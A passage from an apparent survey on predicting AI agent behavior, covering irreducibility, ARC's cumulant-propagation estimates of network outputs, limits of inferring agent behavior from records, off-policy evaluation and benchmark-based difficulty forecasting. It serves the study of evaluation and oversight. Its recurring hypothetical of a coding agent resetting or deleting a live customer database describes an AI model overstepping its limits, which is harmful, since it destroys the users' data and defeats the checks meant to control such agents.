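| 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | A rule with 3 symbols | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not individual cars |
| 110 | 6 | A rule with 63 symbols | Nearly everything, but with no shortcut |
| 110 | 5 | Rule 0 | Only that 01010 never comes back |
| Albert and Culik's | 2 | A rule with 4 unchanging symbols | Three kinds of lasting structure |

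Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The table that describes how blocks of N cells evolve has 2^(3N) entries, but all of them follow from the eight entries of the original rule, so the large table is highly regular. In numerical experiments, they were more likely to find a projection when a table was more regular. They have not proved the conjecture, and part of the evidence comes from sequences that can't recur, like 01010, which give the least informative kind of forecast.

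An evaluator could try the same approach on the coding agent, with coarse states such as "searching", "editing", "testing" and "stuck". The condition would require the next coarse state to depend only on the current one. That fails if two runs are both in "testing" but only one has a test script that writes to the live database. A probabilistic approximation would be good enough for many purposes, but the method for cellular automata accepts only exact matches. A coarse description also has to keep the information the evaluator cares about. Whether the agent deletes the customer database may depend on one wrong character in a file path, which is the kind of detail that coarse-graining drops.

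### Whether irreducibility rules out good predictions

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction. Wolfram never says exactly what "as many steps of computation" means, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make the idea precise.

Irreducibility can be read as a form of the halting problem, which rules out only a single method that works for every case. Zwirn and Delahaye instead define it by how a program's running time grows. Roughly, a process is irreducible if no program can find its result with a slower-growing number of steps, and any other program that finds the result must work through an approximation of each intermediate stage.

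Tabatabaei Ghomi shows the weakness of this definition with a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2^n − 1 additions for n generations. A second doubles the total n times. A third also takes a number of steps proportional to n but wastes several steps per generation. The second and third programs have the same order of growth, but the second finishes earlier, so it can be used to predict the third's result. For up to about ten generations, the first program is also faster than the third. The order of growth determines which program is faster only for long enough runs, and real forecasts have a finite horizon.

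An irreducible process can also be defined as one whose outcome is NP-hard to predict, meaning that no known algorithm finds the exact answer in polynomial time. People handle such problems by accepting approximate answers, as when they seat wedding guests so that friends share tables and enemies don't. Coarse-graining is another way to accept less than the exact answer. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only for someone who demands a method that covers all cases, reaches infinitely far ahead or is infinitely precise. Even the scientific forecasts that everyone considers successful don't meet those standards.

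This is right about what irreducibility proves, but it can make prediction sound easier than it is. A yes-or-no question requires very little precision but can still be hard to answer. The time hierarchy argument in the previous section, for example, concerns a single yes-or-no answer about a run of limited length. For some NP-hard problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly criticizes the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who use irreducibility to define emergence. For Bedau, a large-scale feature is emergent if nobody can derive it from the parts except by simulating them. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that if "derive" means "derive perfectly", every physical system is emergent, because nobody predicts any real system perfectly. But if a good approximation is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to derive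 the feature.

Bedau can reply that emergence comes in degrees, and Huneman's account already combines unpredictable details with regular large-scale behavior. On this view, a system might be more emergent the more detail one has to ignore before one can predict it. Tabatabaei Ghomi finds this idea appealing but doubts that it can rest on irreducibility. Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by the amount of simulation needed, and found that this measure depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. That dependence is a serious problem for a theory of what emergence is, but it matters much less to an evaluator, who already has a particular question, a particular computer and a tolerance for error.

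### Calculating an average from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to calculate a network's average output from its weights instead of running the network on a sample of inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each layer has n neurons, where n is the width. The layer multiplies the n numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The task is to find one particular network's average output over all such inputs, given its weights.

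Their method, cumulant propagation, sends a summary of the distribution through the network in place of individual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together). Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

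1. Start with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, and covariance 0 for every pair.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU, treat each number as Gaussian and calculate its mean and variance after negative values become zero. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is positive.
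4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. After the last weight matrix, report the means.

A small network shows where the errors come from. Two neurons compute x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from inputs x₁ and x₂. Both values have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Step 3 estimates their covariance as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, but the true value is 0.18. A neuron in the next layer then adds the two results and applies another ReLU. The sum has mean 0.80, and if it were Gaussian, its mean after the ReLU would be 0.92. But the sum is never negative, because neither result is, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is still 0.80.

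The approximation is much better in a random network with a large width n. Each neuron sums hundreds of terms with random positive and negative weights, so the total is close to Gaussian, and the covariance between two neurons is typically about 1/√n. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

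### How much work the calculation saves

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² operations, because a weight matrix has n² entries, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time of order n/ε², which is smaller by a factor of n. With a width of 256 and an error of 1/256, their algorithm would need about 17 million operations and sampling about 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and an ε no larger than about 1/n. It also covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU.

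The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested the method on random ReLU networks of width 256, and took the true averages from about 17 billion sampled inputs. With 4 hidden layers, its best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With 8, it could disappear, and the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. The algorithms' errors build up from layer to layer, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The savings are in arithmetic operations, not time. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's code often takes longer than sampling on a real machine because nobody has seriously optimized it.

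The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether the number exceeds 3, and gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs would take. Its relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 runs would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

### Whether a calculation can always match sampling

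The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that something like this is possible for every computation. *Competing with sampling* calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that for any program with random inputs, some estimator can use the program and a short explanation of its structure to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined this word, but Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says it usually means never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. For example, if a program returns 1 on a hundred tested inputs, sampling would suggest that it usually returns 1, but a mechanistic estimate would have to base that conclusion on the program's structure.

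Knowing the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe once by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

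The principle doesn't contradict irreducibility, because it allows the estimator as much time as running the program on the whole sample would take. It is still a bold claim because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

For a while ARC hoped to prove something stronger, that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always makes this sum finite, and found such estimators for several problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. But in December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared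 error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that measures computation by the number of queries to a random function, and it implies that the version about ordinary computation is very likely false. The counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle, but it means that for some processes, random sampling is probably about as good as any method can be, even if the forecaster can read the whole program.

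### From random networks to trained agents

Deployed networks don't have random weights. Training shapes the weights so that particular combinations of neurons matter, and the high-order cumulants that the algorithm drops may then be the important ones. ARC proposes recording which cumulants to track in a file of "advice", which the developer would update at every training step. ARC compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

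Progress on trained networks has been limited. By late 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who used means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues also used their own estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

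Even very small trained networks are hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC has not reached that understanding of a 432-parameter model despite substantial effort. Deep random networks aren't solved either. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with random networks of 8 hidden layers and width 256.

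An agent would add further difficulties. Its inputs are bug reports and source code, for which we have many examples but no formula like the Gaussian. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs, because the repetition lets structure build up and such networks can carry out any computation. A language model also applies the same weights for every token it writes. Between its actions, the agent receives results from compilers, tests and databases, which the calculation would have to model as well. So far, cumulant propagation has trouble with eight layers. To estimate how often the shop's agent deletes the customer database, it would need to carry a distribution over all of this through thousands of tokens.

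## Inferring behavior in a new environment from recorded behavior

Even with unlimited computing power, a forecaster may be unable to tell from an agent's records what it would do in a new environment. Suppose the shop's agent resets the database before every test, and every database in its records was a disposable copy. An agent that resets only copies and an agent that resets any database would both leave these records. The two would behave differently only when connected to the live customer database, so even a million more runs on copies would not show which one the shop has.

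Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable because several answers fit the data, no matter how much data there is. Records can still narrow the range of answers, and researchers have worked out by how much for an agent's next choice and for a new agent's success rate.

### What an observer can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that acts as if it had an internal causal model of its environment. They assume that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility, written Y, is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see, such as whether a patient recovers. Only the agent's choices need to fit this description, and they make no claim about what happens inside the network.

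A structural causal model is a list of equations that each give the value of one variable from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention, written do(z), replaces the equation for a variable Z with the constant z and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking at cases where Z happened to equal z, because whatever made Z equal z in those cases may also have affected the outcome.

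The agent must also be "grounded". For every decision d, its internal model has to give the same probabilities as the training environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the recorded variables. A grounded agent correctly predicts what each decision leads to in training, but its internal model may still be wrong about why.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action because, under every internal model that fits the records, some other action is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. When there are only two actions, the definitions are equivalent.

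### Two internal models that fit the same records

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Recovery depends on the treatment and on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. Hidden traits such as fitness affect both blood pressure and recovery, and they divide patients into five equally common types. The observer can't see a patient's type. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which always sets Z to 1.

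In the table, 1 means the patient recovers. T0 and T1 are the treatments, and A and B are two internal models the AI might have.

| Type | Z in training | T0 in training | T1 in training | A: T0 with drug | A: T1 with drug | B: T0 with drug | B: T1 with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
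| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share recovering | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models reproduce the training columns exactly, and an AI with either model would choose treatment 1 in training, so the records don't show which model the AI has. With the second drug, an AI with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0.

An observer can work out the range of possibilities without listing every model. For the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1, the drug changes nothing. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0. The records contain nothing about how the other 60% would respond with Z at 1, so an internal model can give them any outcome. The worst case for treatment 1 is that none of these patients recover on it and all of them recover on treatment 0. Its advantage is then

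0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

The worst case for treatment 0 is the reverse, which gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's worst-case advantage is above zero, so they can't rule out either one here. The records help a little, because without them both bounds would be −1.

### How common the new situation was in training

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues generalizes this calculation. Let c be what the agent observes before it acts. For an action d, write m(d) for the probability of a training case with both c and z, u(d) for the average utility in such cases, and g(d) for the probability that Z had some other value. The agent is weakly predictable under do(z) if and only if some pair of actions d and d* satisfies

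u(d)·m(d) / (m(d) + g(d)) − (u(d*)·m(d*) + g(d*)) / (m(d*) + g(d*)) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that any fitting model can give to d, and the second is the highest that any can give to d*. If the difference is positive, the agent will not choose d*. The term g measures how much the records leave undetermined. The "only if" part means that when no pair of actions passes the test, there are always two fitting models that disagree about the best action, so a better analysis of the same records can't settle which action is best.

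The formula becomes much simpler if the agent observes nothing before acting. Let p be the share of training cases with Z = z, and let a and b be the recovery rates of the two treatments in those cases. The condition is then

p·a − (p·b + 1 − p) > 0.

In the medical example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and p = 0.4. If the recovery rates were the same but p were above two thirds, the observer could rule out treatment 0. At p = 0.9, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.35 under every model that fits. An evaluator can therefore say much more about a new situation if it was already common in training.

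It helps less if the situation is common only in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the AI to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, for unknown reasons. Their lower bounds are −0.55 and −1, but this theorem is not tight, so the true bounds may be somewhat higher. If the AI learns only that something about Z has changed, the records rule out nothing.

Records from several environments can narrow the range of behavior to expect in a new one, especially if somebody deliberately changed some of the variables that will differ there. For the shop, a few runs on a backed-up database without the usual "copy" label could be more informative than thousands more runs on labeled copies.

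### Learning the internal model by asking questions

An observer who can choose the agent's goals may learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and picks actions to achieve it. The observer offers goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent's choice shows which way is more likely to work, and many such choices reveal the probabilities that govern the environment. For an event of probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

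√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence and δ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible one. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1.

This proof assumes that the agent is competent, but not that it satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice. It gives little information about rare events. For P = 1/10,000 and the same n, the bound is 0.002, twenty times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn such a model from an agent that pursues only immediate results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to the conditions named in its title. These results are consistent with the medical example, where the observer sees the AI pursue a single goal and can't ask about others. The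 observer recovers a model only of the environment in which the agent is already competent.

Inferring the agent's goal is a separate problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behavior fits any goal if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. An agent that fixes bugs may want working software and plan well, or it may want broken software and always choose the worst action for that purpose. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, because the two are about equally simple.

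Their proof assumes that the observer knows all of the agent's behavior, so it limits explanation more than prediction. It becomes a problem for prediction when a forecaster has seen only part of the behavior and tries to predict the rest by guessing the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the observer can see the utility. They also consider a medical AI that maximizes its own measure of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure shows recovery. The lower bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, both bounds are −1.

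### Whether language models fit the assumptions

The bounds require one internal model that stays the same when the environment changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. After further training on a small set of gravitational forces, it predicted forces that implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed from one subset of the data to another. This was a small specialized model and not an agent, but the result shows that accurate predictions in training needn't come from a single mechanism that carries over to new tasks.

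Language models may also fail to take the best action they could find. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build towers from at most five blocks, whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities. An agent like this might be able to check whether a database is a copy but not do it.

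Models also don't always repeat their mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and divided their errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varied between runs (variance). On SWE-bench, variance made up a larger share of the error in runs that took more actions than the median for the same task, although their scores were similar. An agent that always maximizes utility under a fixed model would vary only when several actions tied for the highest utility. Errors that vary between runs reduce the accuracy of forecasts of single runs more than that of forecasts of rates.

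Simple choices look more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks, answering with a single token. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency and nearly always rejected those with both worse returns and worse risks. However, moving an option to another position in the list, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These changes altered the choice itself only when the options were nearly tied. Longer tasks offer more distractions, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behavior was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

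The theory can allow for some of these departures, but the observer can then rule out less. If an agent reliably notices only differences in utility above some threshold λ, the worst-case advantage has to exceed λ instead of zero. If the medical AI's internal probabilities can differ from the recorded ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

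These are all worst cases across the internal models that fit the records. A forecaster who has seen many similar agents might reasonably give model A a probability of 95%. But that number would come from experience with other agents, and this agent's records could not confirm it.

### Estimating a new agent's success rate from an old agent's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy, π_e, would do, using only logs from an old policy, π_b. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after a given history. The environment must stay the same, but the agent doesn't have to be rational or have a causal model. For instance, the shop might use 10,000 logged runs of last year's agent to estimate a new agent's success rate on the same kind of bug.

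Write h_t for everything the agent has seen by step t, and a_t for its action. The probability of a whole run is a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. When we divide the run's probability under the new agent by its probability under the old one, the environment's terms cancel, because both agents face the same environment. This leaves the importance weight

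w = π_e(a_1 | h_1)/π_b(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_e(a_T | h_T)/π_b(a_T | h_T).

If R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure, the average of w × R over the old agent's runs estimates the new agent's success rate. A run that the new agent would produce twice as often as the old one has a w of 2, so it counts twice. The estimate doesn't require knowing how the compiler or the database works, and it is correct on average as long as the old agent had some chance of doing everything the new one might do.

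The trouble is the product. Suppose that at each step, independently, the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new agent picks one of them 65.8% of the time. The ratio is then 1.316 for that action and 0.684 for the other. Its average is 1, and its second moment (the average of its square) is

0.5 × 1.316² + 0.5 × 0.684² ≈ 1.1.

When steps are independent, their second moments multiply, so the second moment of a run's weight is 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50, and 1.1^100, or about 13,800, after 100. The average weight is still 1, so the variance after 100 steps is also about 13,800. Half of the 100-step runs have a weight of about 0.005 or less, and roughly one in a thousand has a weight above 100, so a handful of runs determines the estimate.

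Suppose also that half of all runs succeed, regardless of their weight. To estimate the success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the shop would need about 2.8 million logged runs. Running the new agent 100 times would give the same standard error.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. A common remedy divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This often reduces the variance, but the exponential growth generally remains. Another remedy multiplies the reward at step t by only the weights up to step t, which does not help with a bug fix that the hidden tests score at the end. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this method does not always reduce the variance, even when rewards arrive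 earlier.

### Weighting states instead of whole runs

Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the product by comparing how often each agent visits each state, regardless of how it got there. They illustrate this with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the old agent moves clockwise 60% of the time and the new one moves counterclockwise 60% of the time. The second moment of the weight for a 100-step run is about 5 million. But in the long run both agents visit every state equally often, so each logged step can be weighted by the ratio for its own action alone, whose second moment is 1.17 however long the run.

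In general, let d_e(s) and d_b(s) be the shares of time that the new and old agents spend in state s. Each logged reward gets the weight

d_e(s)/d_b(s) × π_e(a | s)/π_b(a | s).

The state ratio is unknown, but the logs constrain it. In the long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The method uses the old agent's recorded transitions to search for ratios that make the new agent's arrivals and departures balance.

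The old agent must still have visited every state that matters, because if d_b(s) is zero, there are no records to reweight. For example, if last year's agent never worked on the live database, this method can't estimate how the new agent would behave there. The medical observer had the same problem, having no records of how most patients respond with Z at 1.

A state must also contain everything relevant to what happens next. A language-model agent chooses its next action from the whole preceding text, and two long runs almost never have the same text. If the state is the entire history, the state ratio becomes the ratio for the whole sequence, and the exponential growth returns. An evaluator could summarize the history with labels such as "editing" or "testing", but these labels, like other coarse-graining, may omit what determines the next step.

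*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimators on language-model agents that answered questions, shopped on a simulated website and carried out tasks in text-based worlds. To get agents of different quality, the researchers replaced a varying share of their actions, from none to all, with random ones. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary importance sampling tended to rank the agents backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their true order. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised this to 0.48, but the researchers attribute the positive scores to ties from numbers too small for the computer to represent. A learned simulator of the environment did better, at 0.82. Most of these comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, so the exact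 correlations are uncertain.

Theory gives a reason to expect simulators to do better. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, study methods that use the new agent's behavior only on histories in the logs. They prove that no such method can evaluate every history-dependent agent from a number of runs that grows only polynomially with run length, even when the logs cover the environment's hidden states well. A method that fits a model of the environment can also use the new agent's behavior on simulated histories, and in some of these settings a polynomial number of runs is then enough. This guarantee requires either that the old agent's actions did not depend on its history or that each observation reveals enough about the environment's hidden state. A coding agent may meet neither condition, because it remembers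 its earlier steps and may need several commands to find out what is wrong. When neither condition holds, Zhang and Jiang have no guarantee and conjecture that the problem is intractable.

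## Predicting success from the task and the agent's record

A forecaster can also use only the results of earlier runs and ignore how they unfolded. Several benchmarks publish tables of which agents solved which tasks. With such a table and a description of a new task, a forecaster can estimate an agent's chance of success before it starts. For the delivery-date bug, the estimate would use the bug report, the shop's code and the agent's successes and failures on other bugs.

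### Ability minus difficulty

Psychologists use item response theory (IRT) to place test-takers and exam questions on a common scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In AI evaluation, the agents are the test-takers and the tasks are the questions. An agent's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units higher, 95%. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding values that fit the recorded successes and failures. It can do this even if some agents haven't attempted some of the tasks. An agent that solved half of the hard tasks gets a higher ability estimate than one that solved half of the easy tasks, even if the two agents had no tasks in common,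 as long as other agents attempted both sets.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 defensive security tasks, reports a fit of this kind, in which every agent attempted every task four times. On a task of median difficulty, the fitted chances of success for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. If we set the median difficulty to 0, these chances correspond to abilities of 1.21, 0.45 and −0.32. For a harder task with b = 1.5, the formula gives 43%, 26% and 14%. On 66 tasks, even the strongest agent's estimated chance is below one half.

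The Rasch model assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard, which is only roughly true. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models, with a single difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. The formula worked well for most benchmarks that had plenty of scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and on GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted while Gemini models did better. A single ability number can't represent this specialization.

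As with METR's results for GPT-5, a forecast of 50% doesn't mean that the agent would succeed in half of repeated runs of each task. Many result tables contain only one attempt per agent and task, so the fit can't separate luck from a poor match between agent and task.

### Tasks that no agent has tried

The Rasch model can't estimate the difficulty of the delivery-date bug until some agent has tried to fix it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty from the task itself in *Agent Psychometrics*. They first fit the Rasch model to tasks with known results, which gives each of those tasks a difficulty. Then they describe each task by a list of numbers. Some are grades that a language model gives the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy a solution is to check. Others form an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model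 computes from the text. A linear formula, fitted to those difficulties, turns the numbers for a new task into an estimated difficulty. Putting that estimate in place of b in the Rasch formula gives the agent's predicted chance of success.

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified by hiding some of the tasks and predicting which agents had solved them.

| Information about the hidden task | AUROC |
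|---|---|
| None, only each agent's average success rate | 0.718 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 |
| Problem statement, repository, tests and correct solution | 0.841 |
| The actual results on the task (upper bound for the method) | 0.945 |

The best forecast uses the correct solution and the tests, which a benchmark designer has but the shop doesn't. If the shop already had a fix for the delivery-date bug, it wouldn't need the agent. Its forecast would therefore be closer to the second row, perhaps a little above it because the shop can also supply the code. The benefit of the extra material varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the forecast scored 0.789 with the problem statement alone and 0.799 with everything.

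*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also finds that fixed properties of the patch, the repository and the prompt predict success. It avoids grades from a language model because they can change between gradings.

### How much the forecast owes to the task

The AUROC in the top row of the table is surprisingly high for a forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of tasks and a weak one solves 20%, and the forecaster predicts every attempt using its agent's average success rate. In 64% of random pairs of one success and one failure, the success is the strong agent's and the failure is the weak agent's, so the forecaster ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

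*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) found the same problem in real data covering 17 agentic benchmarks, 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, although these averages can't show which of two tasks in the same benchmark is harder. *Messier* (2026), which analyzes 9,299 tasks, likewise suggests that much of the predictable variation in difficulty comes from differences between benchmarks. Task descriptions also contain some information about difficulty within a benchmark.

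Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well a predictor ranks tasks within each benchmark. Their most useful single source of information was the uncertainty of a language model reading about the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short piece of reasoning about each task without attempting it. A small open model then read the text, and at each position they computed the entropy of its probabilities p for the next token,

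H = −Σ p log p,

which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. Entropy alone gave a rank correlation with the true difficulty of 0.193, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The length of the task's text gave 0.086. All their features combined reached 0.399, but only 0.225 on benchmarks that were absent from the training data.

In a variant of the experiment, the predictor had to pick the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark. It was right 68% of the time, or 60% if the benchmark was new to it, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to sort a large pool of candidate tasks, but it is a weak basis for a decision about one bug.

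Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the features for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while running an agent ten times on each would take about 100 million. If one run per task were enough, the reduction would shrink from 25-fold to 2.5-fold. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to produce the 415,470 results in their full collection.

Even a perfect forecast of difficulty would predict only whether agents pass the tests, which is not always the same as doing the task. An OpenAI audit of 138 frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Krsteski and Meyer suggest checking tasks that turn out much harder than predicted for such faults, and checking tasks that turn out much easier for leaks into training data. They give one example of each from the Django repository. Agents succeeded 9% of the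 time on a task whose prompt lacked necessary information, and 72% of the time on a task that had leaked into training data. Both examples fit the suggestion, but the predictor gave the two tasks the same difficulty, so the success rates alone would have been enough to flag them.

### New agents and new benchmarks

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, and add them:

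P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)).

This gives a forecast for an agent on a task it hasn't tried, provided the agent has been tested on other tasks and other agents have been tested on that task. On SWE-bench Verified, such forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.930, close to the upper bound of 0.949. Other agents had already attempted these tasks, and a forecast based only on their success rate on each task would have scored 0.852. Other agents' results on a task therefore seem to be at least as useful for prediction as a detailed description of it.

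The method cannot forecast the performance of a completely new model, which is what a developer needs before a release. The developer can fill this gap by running the model on a few well-chosen tasks. The most informative tasks are those with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This quantity is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9, where success is expected and so reveals little about ability. In tests with 30 pairings, the sum of the two ability numbers, which requires no runs of the agent, gave forecasts as accurate as those based on its results on about 10 randomly chosen tasks. After roughly 40 tasks, the choice of method no longer mattered.

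Success is harder to predict on new benchmarks. The best version of the method, trained on three coding benchmarks and tested on a fourth, SWE-bench Pro, scored 0.696. A baseline that used only the language model's past success rate scored 0.571, and the upper bound was 0.913. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such forecasts as a coarse first estimate. They also warn that adding the model's ability to the scaffold's may stop working as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

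### Ability profiles

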